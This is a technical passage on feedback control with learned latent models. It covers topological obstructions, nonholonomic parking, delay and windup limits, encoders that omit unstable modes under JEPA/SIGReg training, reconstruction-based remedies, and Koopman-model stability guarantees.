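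Two latent coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, do represent the circle without a break. From them a controller can compute the torque

u = Kp sin(θ_goal − θ) − Kd · dθ/dt

which is continuous everywhere. It is zero when the arm points exactly away from the goal, so an arm at rest there stays there. Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, proved that no continuous feedback can avoid every such failure. Their theorem covers any mechanical system with a rotating part and assumes that the controller knows the true state.

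Each state of the joint is a point on a cylinder, with the angle running around it and the angular velocity along it. The states at rest form a ring around the cylinder. If the target were stable and attracted every state, the closed loop would carry the whole ring towards one point. But a ring around a cylinder cannot shrink to a point without tearing, and continuous motion cannot tear it. The target therefore cannot be stable and attract every state, even if the controller has memory.

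In practice, the delay is often short. For a joint with unit inertia, Kp = 10 and Kd = 2, an arm released 0.1 degrees from the position opposite the goal takes about three seconds to move 60 degrees away from it, and then settles at the goal. A discontinuous control law can avoid this delay by always turning the shorter way, but near the half-turn, noise can repeatedly reverse the direction it selects. *Hybrid Kinematic Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions* (2017) describes this problem for rotating bodies in three dimensions. The usual remedy is hysteresis, in which the controller keeps its direction until the other way is shorter by a clear margin. *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022) explains that a larger margin tolerates more noise but sometimes sends the body the longer way.

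A controller that counts full turns can also rotate a body unnecessarily, which engineers call unwinding. Bhat and Bernstein consider a PD law with a target of zero and a body that starts at an angle of 720 degrees. The body is already in the target orientation, but the law rotates it through at least two full turns before it stops. An encoder that receives a single image cannot cause unwinding, because the image is the same after every full turn.

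### Parking a car

A car can reach any position and heading in an empty car park, but it cannot move sideways. The simplest model with this restriction, the unicycle, has a driving speed v and a turning rate ω as inputs:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = ω

Suppose each of the robot's two inputs is a linear function of the errors in x, y and θ. The robot stops wherever both inputs are zero. This gives two equations in three unknowns, so the stopping points form a line through the target, and the robot may stop half a metre to the side of it. An encoder with one latent coordinate per input has the same problem, because many poses have the same two latent coordinates as the goal.

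Nonlinear laws have the same problem if they are continuous and depend only on the current state. Roger Brockett proved this in 1983 with a condition that Sontag explains in *Stability and Stabilization* using a shopping cart. If a continuous feedback stabilises the target, then the states and inputs near it, including combinations that the feedback never uses, must produce every sufficiently small velocity. The cart fails this condition because no nearby state and input produce a purely sideways velocity. With θ near zero, dx/dt can be zero only if v is zero, and then dy/dt is zero too.

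*Feedback Control of a Nonholonomic Car-like Robot* (De Luca, Oriolo and Samson, 1998) analyses a car with two inputs, driving speed and steering rate, and four coordinates, two for its position, one for its heading and one for the angle of its front wheels. The car's linear approximation at the target is not controllable, so linear feedback fails even when the car starts very close to the target. The cart-pole also has fewer inputs than coordinates, but its linear approximation at the target is controllable.

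Unlike a robot arm with a motor at every joint, the car is easier to control when following a trajectory than when holding a position. De Luca and colleagues show that the car's linear approximation along a straight path is controllable as long as the car keeps moving, so linear feedback can keep it on the path. A latent space that works well for following a filmed route may therefore be useless for parking at the end of it.

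Each known way of parking by feedback has a drawback. *Nonholonomic Robot Parking by Feedback* (Todorovski, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance to the target and two angles instead of x, y and θ. In these coordinates, it finds smooth control laws with strictly decreasing Lyapunov functions. But the direction to the target is undefined at the target, and close to it a millimetre of displacement can change that direction completely. An encoder for such a law would therefore have to give very different angles for nearly identical images. In x, y and θ, the robot converges to the target, but the target is not Lyapunov stable.

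The control law can also depend on time. Smooth laws that vary periodically can stabilise the target for a class of plants that includes the unicycle, as *Small-time stabilization of nonholonomic or underactuated mechanical systems* (2019) recounts. Todorovski and colleagues warn that these laws can make the robot oscillate and may be sensitive to delays, which is a drawback with a camera in the loop. They also mention a controller for unicycles with camera sensors that switches between laws and has a proof of global asymptotic stability. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) changes the objective and uses randomness to make the distribution of the robot's states converge, which is possible even where no smooth law stabilises a single point.

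### Constant loads

A PD law produces no force when the plant is at rest at the target. If something pushes on the plant there, it has to settle elsewhere. For a unit mass with a constant load F,

dv/dt = −Kp e − Kd v + F

where e is the position error. At rest the left side and v are both zero, so

e = F / Kp

With Kp = 10, a one-kilogram mass on a vertical track comes to rest 98 cm below its target. Raising Kp to 981 reduces the error to 1 cm but requires a faster camera. A controller can instead cancel the load, as CON's does with its learned potential force, but this needs an accurate model.

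An integral term needs no such model. Its force keeps changing until the error is zero, so the plant can rest only at the target. With Kp = 10 and Kd = 2, the loop for this mass is stable if the integral gain Ki is below 20.

The accumulated error can also grow when it should not. Suppose an obstacle holds the mass half a metre from its target for ten seconds, with Ki = 2. The integral term builds up a force of 10 newtons. When someone removes the obstacle, that force remains, and the proportional term cannot balance it until the mass is a metre past the target. The accumulated error falls only while the mass is on the far side. Engineers call this windup. It also happens when a motor reaches its maximum force, so practical controllers usually stop accumulating error at that limit. Detecting an obstacle is harder, because the motor may be well below its limit.

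### Slow images and delay

A controller that gets its information from images acts on old positions. The calculation is simplest for NewtonianVAE's latent model with A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. With the target at zero and a PD law,

v(t+1) = v(t) + Δt (−Kp h(t) − Kd v(t))

h(t+1) = h(t) + Δt v(t+1)

One step multiplies the pair (h, v) by a two-by-two matrix with determinant 1 − KdΔt and trace 2 − KdΔt − KpΔt². Such a loop is asymptotically stable when the determinant lies between −1 and 1 and the size of the trace is less than one plus the determinant. For positive gains, this reduces to

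Kp Δt² + 2 Kd Δt < 4

With ProCL's gains, Kp = 10 and Kd = 2, the time step must be below 0.46 seconds for the system to be stable. At 0.5 seconds, the position changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows by 50% each time. Adding damping by raising Kd to 10 lowers the limit to 0.18 seconds.

A real mass tolerates less because the motor holds its force constant between frames and the velocity estimate lags behind the motion. Camera and neural network processing may also delay the force by a whole frame. The table gives the limits for the same unit mass and gains, with a perfect encoder.

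| Loop | Frame interval must be below |
|---|---|
| Latent model | 0.46 s |
| Real mass, constant force between frames | 0.24 s |
| Real mass, force also one frame late | 0.10 s |

The latent model's stability at four frames per second is therefore weak evidence that the real mass is stable at that rate. The limits also shrink as the gains rise. Cutting the sag on the vertical track to 1 cm requires a Kp about a hundred times higher. If Kd rises to keep the same damping ratio, every limit in the table becomes about ten times shorter, and the last one falls to 0.01 seconds, or 100 frames per second.

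A high frame rate does not compensate for images that arrive late. With continuous measurements and ProCL's gains, a delay of 0.17 seconds makes the unit mass unstable. With the gains that Jaques and colleagues used, Kp = 8 and Kd = 0.5, and no integral term, the limit is 0.06 seconds, about two frames of ordinary video. Friction in the plant raises these limits. For an upright pole of length l, no PD gains on the angle can keep it up if the delay is √(2l/g) or longer, which is 0.45 seconds for a one-metre pole and 0.14 seconds for a ten-centimetre one.

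### Weak motors and contact

Motor limits matter much more for an unstable plant than for a frictionless mass, which still reaches its target, only more slowly. If a cart can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², no controller can save a pole at rest that leans more than 11.5 degrees, because gravity tips it faster than the cart can correct. The limit also applies to forces planned in advance, and De Luca and colleagues point out that a plan that already uses the maximum input leaves no room for feedback.

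Contact breaks the assumption of smooth motion. An impact changes the velocity almost instantly, and a gripper controls an object only while touching it. Images also show little of the force between rigid objects. A metal block resting against a wall looks the same whether the robot presses it with one newton or fifty. Under a PD law, that force depends on how far behind the wall the encoded goal lies. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, an encoding error of 5 mm changes the force by 5 newtons. In the USB experiment, the latent law was used for the easier task of lining the plug up above the socket.

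Friction in the joints can stop an arm short of its goal when the proportional force is too weak to move it. An integral term eventually frees the arm, but the arm may then overshoot, stick on the other side and repeat the cycle.

When an obstacle lies between the arm and its goal, the controller must select a way around it as well as apply a force. Sontag illustrates this with a dog that wants to reach a cat behind a barrier. At some position the dog must switch from going left to going right, so no continuous control law works from every starting position. A PD law does not include this choice and can leave the arm pressing against the obstacle.

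## Unstable motions that the encoder leaves out

Even when a simple law can stabilise a plant, a poor encoder can make the task impossible. The first section described a plant with one coordinate that grows by 10% per step and another that halves. Suppose a single input acts on both:

x₁(t+1) = 1.1 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + u(t)

A designer with access to both coordinates could choose u = −0.6 x₁. Then x₁ halves at each step, and x₂ also goes to zero because its input shrinks to zero.

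Suppose the encoder outputs only x₂. The latent dynamics model z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + u(t) predicts every latent state exactly, over any number of steps. With the law u = −0.3 z, the latent state shrinks by 80% per step. But if the plant starts with x₂ at zero and x₁ one millimetre from its target, the latent state is zero, so the input is zero, and both stay zero. After 50 steps x₁ is 117 mm from its target. Changing the gain makes no difference, because the latent state it multiplies is always zero.

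### Detectability

An encoder that output only x₁ would cause no such trouble, because x₂ dies out by itself. A plant and encoder are detectable if every motion that leaves no trace in the latent state dies out by itself. For a linear plant x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) and a linear encoder z = E x, there is a simple test. The pair is not detectable if some nonzero vector v satisfies

A v = λ v, E v = 0 and |λ| ≥ 1

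The first equation means that, without an input, a deviation along v is multiplied by λ at each step. The second means that this deviation does not change the latent state. In the example, v is (1, 0) and λ is 1.1. A factor of exactly 1 also fails the test. A cart on a level track stays wherever someone leaves it, so if the encoder omits its position, the controller cannot bring it to a target.

In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun, Anderson and Bounou (2026) prove that a controller that receives only latent states can stabilise a linear plant if and only if the plant and encoder together are detectable. They assume that feedback on the full state could stabilise the plant. Their encoder receives observations that are a linear function of the state, a simple stand-in for camera images.

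Detectability is necessary because two runs of the plant from states that differ by v have the same latent states, so the controller issues the same inputs in both. After t steps the runs differ by λᵗv, which does not shrink, so they cannot both reach the target. In the example, the controller cannot distinguish a start one millimetre to the left from a start one millimetre to the right.

The proof of the converse builds a controller around an observer like the one Lee and colleagues used to balance a real pole, but with latent states in place of images. If the plant and encoder are detectable, the designer can choose the observer's correction so that the estimation error goes to zero.

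This controller has memory, and a fixed gain on the current latent state may not be enough. For example, an encoder that outputs only the position of a frictionless mass passes the test, because any motion of the mass changes its position. But the controller must remember earlier positions to damp the oscillations.

### Why common training allows the omission

Many recent latent models have no decoder. Training adjusts the encoder and latent dynamics model together so that the predicted next latent state matches the encoding of the actual next observation. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). As with ProCL, an encoder that gives every image the same latent state would make prediction trivial, so the loss needs another term to prevent this collapse.

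A common choice is SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization, which Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, introduced for training image encoders. It pushes the latent states in a batch towards a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a spread of one in every direction. Testing this directly is hard when the latent state has many coordinates, so SIGReg tests one direction at a time:

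1. Draw a random direction w and project each latent state onto it, which gives one number hᵢ = wᵀzᵢ per latent state.
2. Average cos(ωhᵢ) and sin(ωhᵢ) over the batch, for a range of frequencies ω.
3. Compare these averages with e^(−ω²/2) and 0, the values for a standard Gaussian, and penalise the squared differences.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the penalties.

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projection onto every direction is a standard Gaussian, then so is the whole distribution. A constant encoder scores badly because its projections have no spread at all. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder from images alone with just two terms:

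loss = ‖predicted z(t+1) − encoded z(t+1)‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg

Neither term depends on whether the latent state contains the information needed for control. In the two-coordinate example, an encoder could output only x₂, divided by its standard deviation in the recordings. If the recorded values of x₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, the latent state is a standard Gaussian and every prediction is exact. Both terms are then at their minimum, even though the latent state omits x₁.

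Toso and colleagues extend this construction to larger linear plants. With suitable data, an encoder can minimize the loss while dropping every unstable mode. This shows that a bad minimum exists, but not that training will reach it. An encoder that output only x₁ would also predict perfectly, so minimizing prediction error does not determine which of the two coordinates the encoder keeps.

In practice SIGReg may not reach its target. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that the features SIGReg produces on image datasets are not isotropic Gaussian. The construction works even when SIGReg does reach its target exactly.

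Recordings of an unstable plant can make the problem worse, because an operator who keeps the plant from falling over rarely lets it move far in the unstable direction. Toso and colleagues imitated this with a plant that has two modes, one multiplied by 1.25 at each step and the other by 0.85. The starting deviations had a spread of 0.01 in the unstable direction and 0.3 in the stable one. The encoder received six numbers, each a fixed mixture of the two coordinates, and had to output a single number. With SIGReg, the latent model learned a badly misaligned unstable direction, and the LQR feedback computed from it failed on the plant.

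The same happened on a linearised cart-pole with three latent coordinates, the minimum for this system because only one of its four modes dies out by itself.

### Reconstructing the inputs

As a remedy, Toso and colleagues propose adding a network that takes the first and last latent states of a short recording, z(t) and z(t+H), and reconstructs all H inputs that the plant received in between. Training penalises the squared error of this reconstruction, which they call endpoint inverse dynamics.

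The horizon H matters. In the example, the flawed encoder passes the test for H = 1, because

u(t) = z(t+1) − 0.5 z(t)

For H = 2 it fails. The last latent state is

z(t+2) = 0.25 z(t) + 0.5 u(t) + u(t+1)

which is one equation with two unknown inputs. An encoder that outputs both coordinates supplies a second equation,

x₁(t+2) = 1.21 x₁(t) + 1.1 u(t) + u(t+1)

and the two together determine both inputs.

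The theorem behind the method covers linear plants with an affine encoder and affine reconstruction. If the reconstruction is exact, the encoder preserves every direction in which a sequence of H inputs can move the plant. If those directions include all the modes that do not decay, the plant and encoder together are detectable.

The theorem also assumes that the recorded inputs are varied enough, a condition called excitation. From almost every starting state, each input in the sequence must vary freely over at least some small range, whatever the other inputs are. Random inputs satisfy this, but a feedback law without added noise does not. For example, if the recordings came from the feedback law u = −0.3 x₂, the flawed encoder's first latent state would determine every later input.

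Exact reconstruction also limits compression. The latent state needs at least H coordinates per input, one for each number to reconstruct. In the example, one step of input shifts x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, and shifting x₁ alone takes two steps. More generally, if a controllable plant has n state variables and one input, moving it purely along an unstable mode takes n steps. The theorem then covers that mode only if H = n, which requires n latent coordinates and so rules out compression.

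Toso and colleagues therefore penalize the reconstruction error without requiring it to reach zero. A second theorem suggests why this can still help. Over a long horizon, an input's effect on an unstable mode grows while its effect on the other modes fades. In the example, after 20 steps the first input has shifted x₁ by 6.1 times the input's size and x₂ by about two millionths of that size. Any useful estimate of the early inputs therefore has to come from x₁.

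The theorem states that, as H grows, the directions in which random inputs most move the plant converge to the unstable directions. It doesn't cover what a network learns from the plant. It also excludes modes with a factor of exactly 1, such as the position of a cart.

### Balancing a simulated pole

Toso and colleagues tested the method on a simulated nonlinear cart-pole. The encoder mapped 128-by-128-pixel camera images and direct measurements of all four state variables to 192 latent coordinates, so the controller did not rely on images alone. The researchers linearised the latent dynamics model at the upright position and computed an LQR feedback from the linearised model. A trial counted as a success if the state was close to upright after 300 steps.

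With next-latent prediction and SIGReg, latent LQR succeeded in none of ten trials. With input reconstruction in place of SIGReg, it succeeded in all ten, and the state was near upright in 99.9% of the steps. Even with so few trials, the results are compatible only with a true success rate below about 31% in the first case and above about 69% in the second. However, the trials varied the starting state but not the training, and the published settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would differ between training runs.

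Despite the failures with SIGReg, the encoder must have kept some information about the unstable mode, because planners balanced the pole with the same models. One of the SIGReg controllers also recovered the pole from a small region around upright. LQR relies on a linear approximation of the latent model at one point, and this approximation was poor. The theory describes an encoder that loses a mode completely, whereas in this experiment input reconstruction seems to have improved an inaccurate local model.

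Giving the latent dynamics model the last five inputs instead of one also prevented some of the failures. With this change, a SIGReg model trained on multi-step prediction went from no successes to four in ten.

A related test used iBOT, a pretrained image encoder whose weights the researchers kept fixed. A version that reconstructed each input from consecutive latent states succeeded with LQR in all ten trials when it received both images and the measured state, but in none when it received only images. The researchers attribute the failures to the encoder, which did not reliably recover velocity from a few frames. A model that received only the measured state succeeded in eight of ten trials with endpoint reconstruction and two of ten with SIGReg.

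If the benefit comes from preserving unstable modes, it should be small on a plant that has none. Toso and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass in a maze, again with images and measured state. Latent LQR reached the goal in six of ten trials with SIGReg and in seven or eight with the various forms of input reconstruction. An LQR controller that used the true dynamics reached it in eight.

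### Reconstructing whole trajectories

A second remedy brings back the decoder. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, encode only the first state of a recording. The latent dynamics model then runs forward for T steps with the recorded inputs, and a decoder D turns each predicted latent state ẑ(t) back into a full state. The loss is the average over t = 0, …, T of

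‖x(t) − D(ẑ(t))‖²

Their encoder receives the complete measured state and no images.

The two-coordinate example shows why a long horizon helps. Suppose both coordinates start at random values with a spread of one, and the inputs are zero. If the encoder outputs only x₂, the decoder has no information about x₁, so the squared error grows as 1.21ᵗ. If the encoder outputs only x₁, the error comes from x₂ and shrinks as 0.25ᵗ. At T = 0, where the task is only to reconstruct the current state, both encoders have an expected loss of 1. Averaged over 50 steps, the loss is about 1,560 for the encoder that drops the unstable coordinate and 0.026 for the one that keeps it.

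A designer who computes the feedback from the latent model needs an encoder that does more than keep the unstable modes. Lutkus and colleagues also require what they call invariance, which means that the part of the state the encoder leaves out must not influence the part it keeps. Otherwise, the next latent state depends on information missing from the current one, and no latent model can predict it exactly.

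They illustrate the problem with a plant that has one unstable coordinate and two others that die out together:

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₃(t) + u₂(t)

x₃(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t)

The encoder outputs the unstable coordinate and x₂ but leaves out x₃. The plant is detectable from these outputs, since x₂ and x₃ both die out without an input. Because the latent model lacks x₃, it predicts x₂(t+1) = u₂(t). Under the feedback u₂ = 0.9 x₂, x₂ shrinks by 10% per step in the latent model. On the plant, the same feedback makes x₂ and x₃ grow by 12% per step.

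A feedback gain stabilises the latent loop if and only if it stabilises the deployed loop, provided the plant and encoder are detectable, the invariance condition holds and no latent coordinate is redundant. The main theorem shows that training can bring an encoder close enough to these conditions when the plant, encoder, decoder and latent model are all linear. The recordings must also start from random states spread equally in all directions and use random inputs. The full loss also penalises latent prediction errors and includes a regulariser to prevent redundant latent coordinates.

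If the horizon is long enough and the weights on these two terms are large enough, every global minimum of the loss gives a latent model that the designer can use to compute a stabilising feedback for the plant. The latent state needs only as many coordinates as the plant has modes that do not decay. The proof uses a feedback that minimises the H∞ norm of the latent loop, which is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a sustained disturbance. In the experiments, LQR usually worked about as well.

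This is a proof about the deployed loop, the strongest kind of claim described in the first section. But it does not cover nonlinear plants or images, and it assumes that the optimiser finds a global minimum.

### Why one step or prediction alone is not enough

Lutkus and colleagues prove that dropping the decoder and predicting latent states further ahead, which would take less computation, does not ensure that the encoder keeps every mode that does not die out. Under mild conditions on the plant's modes and the number of latent coordinates, the latent prediction loss has, for every horizon, a global minimum that leaves out such a mode. No gain on the latent state can then stabilise the plant. A longer horizon does not help because, as in the opening example, a model that predicts x₂ exactly over one step also does so over a thousand. Adding latent coordinates does not always help either,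 because an encoder with only one coordinate fewer than the plant can still leave out the one needed to stabilise it.

Reconstructing only one step ahead can fail too. Lutkus and colleagues consider plants with one unstable and one stable coordinate, in which the stable coordinate pushes the unstable one with strength η:

x₁(t+1) = λᵤ x₁(t) + η x₂(t) + b₁ u(t)

x₂(t+1) = λₛ x₂(t) + b₂ u(t)

With a single latent coordinate and T = 1, the loss of the lowest-loss latent model grows at most in proportion to η. If some feedback gain stabilises both a latent model and the plant, that model's loss grows at least as fast as η². So for large η, no gain that stabilises the lowest-loss model also stabilises the plant.

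This matters for methods such as E2C, whose loss reconstructs only the current image and the next one. The theorem shows that one-step reconstruction does not always prevent the encoder from leaving out unstable motions. It concerns a particular family of linear plants, so it does not show that E2C fails.

It is less clear how long the horizon must be. For this family, the horizon that the main theorem requires grows as η⁸, so doubling the coupling η multiplies it by 256, but two steps were enough in a numerical example.

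### A flexible arm with 40 state variables

Lutkus and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated flexible arm that has to balance upright. The arm is one metre long and has 20 rigid sections joined by springs, which gives 40 state variables. A single input applies the same torque at every joint. Gravity makes one bending motion unstable, and small deviations along it grow by 12.9% every 0.05 seconds.

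They first trained linear models with four latent coordinates on a linear approximation of the arm. The table shows how many of eight training runs produced a latent LQR feedback that stabilised this approximation. The orthogonality regulariser keeps the rows of the encoder matrix perpendicular and of unit length. Here, as in practice, SIGReg acts on the states along the trajectories.

| Training loss | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 40 |
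|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory reconstruction, orthogonality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Trajectory reconstruction, SIGReg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Latent prediction only, orthogonality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent prediction only, SIGReg | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Trajectory reconstruction needed a horizon of at least 20 steps, over which an unstable deviation grows about elevenfold. Prediction with SIGReg (last row) can in theory lose every unstable mode, but it stabilised the arm in most runs and did better than reconstruction at short horizons. A bad minimum exists, but training often did not reach it. This success was fragile because the researchers had chosen the SIGReg weight that gave the most stable runs, and with other regularisers prediction alone almost never worked.

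The fragility also showed on the nonlinear arm, where the researchers tested H∞ feedback computed from linear models trained on 1,000 recordings of the linear arm. When the models were trained with latent prediction and SIGReg, the feedback succeeded in 40% of trials with the tip starting 2 cm to the side. With trajectory reconstruction and the orthogonality regulariser, it succeeded in every trial, even from 80 cm.

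In one test, they trained neural networks on 2,000 two-second recordings of the nonlinear arm. They then released the arm from rest with some sections bent as far as 122 degrees from upright and the tip 70 cm to the side. LQR feedback brought the arm upright when it used the model trained on trajectory reconstruction, but with the model trained on latent prediction and SIGReg, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

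The eigenvalues of the two latent models explain the difference. The first had an unstable eigenvalue almost equal to the arm's, and the second had only stable ones. If an encoder E keeps an unstable mode v with eigenvalue λ, and the latent model predicts exactly, then the model must also multiply E v by λ, because E(A v) = λ E v. A stable latent model of an unstable plant is therefore a warning sign that either the model predicts badly or the encoder has left out the unstable mode. CON is stable by construction, so it cannot correctly model an upright pole.

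The successful feedback used a linear approximation of the encoder at the upright position instead of the encoder network itself, so it was in effect a linear law acting on 40 measured numbers. In another test with a different regulariser, this approach succeeded from every starting state, up to a tip displacement of 80 cm. With the encoder network in the loop, the success rate fell to between 55% and 75% for displacements of 10 cm or more. Lutkus and colleagues suggest that a network trained mostly on small deviations extrapolates poorly to large ones.

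Finding a global minimum was also harder with several unstable modes. When the researchers gave the linear arm three unstable modes, none of 80 training runs with ordinary random initialisation captured all three, at any horizon. To solve this, they estimated the factor by which the recorded states grew per step and set the latent model to multiply every latent coordinate by that factor. They kept the model fixed for the first 500 training steps. All 80 runs then captured all three modes at every horizon they tried.

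### Comparing the two remedies

Trajectory reconstruction has stronger theoretical support. Exact input reconstruction can establish that the encoder keeps the unstable modes, and hence that some stabilising controller exists. Lutkus and colleagues point out that a designer may still be unable to compute that controller from the learned latent model, because nothing in the theorem enforces invariance. Their own result provides a feedback that stabilises the plant, even though the reconstruction error stays above zero.

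Trajectory reconstruction also allows much more compression than exact input reconstruction. For a controllable linear plant with 40 state variables, one input and one unstable mode, it needs only one latent coordinate, while the theorem for exact input reconstruction requires 40.

When the observations are images, however, reconstructing a trajectory requires the decoder to predict every pixel over many steps, including shadows and background movement that have nothing to do with control. Input reconstruction only has to recover a few motor commands, regardless of the image's size. Lutkus and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it computationally more attractive for images.

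The recordings for trajectory reconstruction are also harder to collect. Its proof assumes starting states spread in all directions, so many recordings of a real balancing robot would have to begin with the robot already falling. With input reconstruction, the robot can start near its balance point if the inputs are varied enough.

Designers therefore have good reason to prefer trajectory reconstruction if they can measure the full state and the plant can safely fall over during data collection. With a camera, input reconstruction is the more practical choice, but its best results on the cart-pole came from encoders that also received the measured state. Lutkus and colleagues say that a goal for future work is to prove that input reconstruction leads to a stabilising controller.

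## Stable in the latent model, unstable on the robot

A stability check on the latent model can be wrong even when the encoder keeps the plant's whole state. Abuduweili and Liu trained 40 controllers on simulated plants, with an encoder that copies the measured state into the latent state and adds further coordinates. All 40 were stable in their latent models, but the added coordinates made them unstable on the plants.

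### Koopman models

Most encoders so far compress. A Koopman model does the opposite and adds coordinates until the nonlinear plant looks linear. Shang, Cortés and Zheng (2025), in *On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control*, give an example where this works perfectly:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.5 x₂(t) − 5 x₁(t)² + u(t)

Only the square is nonlinear. Adding it as a third coordinate, z₃ = x₁², gives

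x₂(t+1) = 1.5 x₂(t) − 5 z₃(t) + u(t)

z₃(t+1) = 0.81 z₃(t)

and all three coordinates now follow linear rules. Shang and colleagues prove that when such a lifting is exact, LQR on the lifted model is optimal for the nonlinear plant and brings it to the target from every starting state.

The idea goes back to Bernard Koopman, who in 1931 described a system through functions of its state instead of the state itself. The Koopman operator takes any function φ(x) and returns φ(f(x)), the value of φ one step later. The operator is linear in φ even when f is nonlinear, but it acts on infinitely many functions. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to approximate it with a finite list of functions. The most common method, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), fixes the list in advance, for example as powers of the state, and finds the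 matrices A and B by least squares. Neural Koopman models learn the functions along with A and B.

A finite list of functions of the state rarely gives an exact linear model. Abuduweili and Liu prove that no finite list of smooth functions that includes the state itself gives an exact model of a pendulum in the form z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t), where z(t) contains the functions' values. Because A and B are constant, the model responds to a small push in the same way at every equilibrium, but a real pendulum returns to the hanging position after a push and falls away from the upright one.

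### Two loops and two matrices

Close to the target, first derivatives decide whether the deployed loop is stable. Write A_p and B_p for the derivatives of the plant's next state with respect to its state and input, and J for the derivative of the encoder, all at the target. A small deviation x has the latent state Jx, so the control law applies u = −KJx. The latent loop is z(t+1) = (A − BK) z(t), as in the first section, and the deployed loop becomes

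x(t+1) ≈ G x(t), with G = A_p − B_p K J

The target is locally exponentially stable if every eigenvalue of G has magnitude below 1, and unstable if any has magnitude above 1. The usual check uses the eigenvalues of A − BK instead.

Abuduweili and Liu illustrate the difference with a plant that has a single state variable:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + 0.2 x(t)² + u(t)

The encoder outputs z₁ = x and z₂ = x², and the latent model is

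z₁(t+1) = 1.1 z₁(t) + 0.2 z₂(t) + u(t)

z₂(t+1) = −0.1 z₁(t) + 0.9 z₂(t) − 0.75 u(t)

The first line predicts the plant's next state without any error, while the second only approximates the next square. LQR with equal weights on state and input gives

u = −0.022 z₁ + 0.863 z₂

and the latent loop has eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.38, so it is stable. On the plant, x² is negligible beside x near the target. The second term of the control law therefore does almost nothing, and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − 0.022 = 1.078.

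When both loops start at x = 0.01, the latent model predicts −0.0008 for the square of x after one step, although the square of a real number cannot be negative. In the latent loop, the control law uses this value and produces a braking input of −0.00094. In the deployed loop, the encoder recomputes the square as 0.00012, so the input is only −0.00014. After 30 steps, x has fallen to 0.003 in the latent loop, but the plant has reached 1.29 and is diverging. From a start at −0.01, the plant settles at −0.073 instead of at the target.

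### When stability carries over

There are two ways to find the next latent state after a small deviation v. One is to let the plant move and encode the result, which gives J A_p v. The other is to encode first and let the model predict, which gives A J v. First-order matching means that the two agree for every deviation, and likewise for every small input:

A J = J A_p and B = J B_p

If both equations hold, then

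(A − BK) J = J A_p − J B_p K J = J G

Now take any eigenvalue λ of the deployed loop, with G v = λ v. Applying the equation to v gives

(A − BK) J v = λ J v

The encoder copies the state, so the first entries of Jv are v itself, and Jv cannot be zero. So λ is also an eigenvalue of the latent loop. If all eigenvalues of the latent loop lie inside the unit circle, those of the deployed loop do too, and the target is locally exponentially stable on the plant.

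The latent loop can be unstable even when the plant is stable. It has extra eigenvalues, which belong to latent states that the encoder never produces near the target, and an unstable eigenvalue among these does not affect the plant.

In the example, the slope of x² at zero is zero, so matching requires replacing the coefficients −0.1 and −0.75 with zero. With that change, LQR gives u = −0.703 z₁ − 0.199 z₂, and the deviation on the plant shrinks to 40% of its size at each step. The model predicts x one step ahead exactly as well as before, so testing that prediction could not have revealed the problem.

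### How much mismatch is allowed

A model trained on data never matches exactly. The mismatch in the closed loop is the matrix

M = J G − (A − BK) J

Let d be the size of the smallest change to A − BK that would put an eigenvalue on the unit circle, and let ‖M‖ be the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Abuduweili and Liu prove that if the latent loop is stable and ‖M‖ < d, the target is locally exponentially stable on the plant.

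The proof extends the previous argument. For an eigenvector v of length 1,

(λI − (A − BK)) J v = M v

If λ were on or outside the unit circle, the matrix on the left would multiply the length of every vector by at least d. Since Jv is at least as long as v, the left side would have a length of at least d, but the right side is shorter than d.

For the example with one state variable, ‖M‖ is 0.083 and d is 0.023, so the controller correctly fails the test. The tolerance d is less than half the gap of 0.05 between the larger eigenvalue, 0.95, and the stability limit of 1. Other controllers may fail the test and still be stable on the plant.

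The mismatch also depends on the feedback gain:

M = (J A_p − A J) − (J B_p − B) K J

A large gain K amplifies any error in B. Across the model types that Abuduweili and Liu tested, gains reached about 6,300. The two brackets can also cancel for one particular gain, but retuning the controller then breaks the guarantee. If both brackets are zero, the guarantee holds for every gain that stabilises the latent loop.

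### Guarantees from proportional errors

Earlier guarantees limit the size of the prediction error rather than its derivatives. The bound by Lutkus and colleagues, described in the section on ProCL, allows a constant error, so it guarantees convergence only to a region around the target. Convergence to the target itself is possible if the error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target.

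Mamakoukas, Abraham and Murphey (2020), in *Learning Stable Models for Prediction and Control*, derive such a condition for functions of the measured state. Suppose the lifted state follows

dz/dt = A z + ε

where A is stable and ε is the model's error. Choose a positive definite matrix Q, solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, and take V = zᵀPz. Then

dV/dt = −zᵀQz + 2 zᵀPε

The first term is always negative, and the second can cancel it only if ε is large enough. V falls whenever ‖ε‖ ≤ α‖z‖, where α is less than the smallest eigenvalue of Q divided by twice the largest eigenvalue of P. Mamakoukas and colleagues checked this condition along one simulated trajectory of a pendulum under LQR control. It held only for the last two seconds with their first list of functions, and from about half a second onwards with a better list. This check covers only the states on that trajectory, not a region around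 it.

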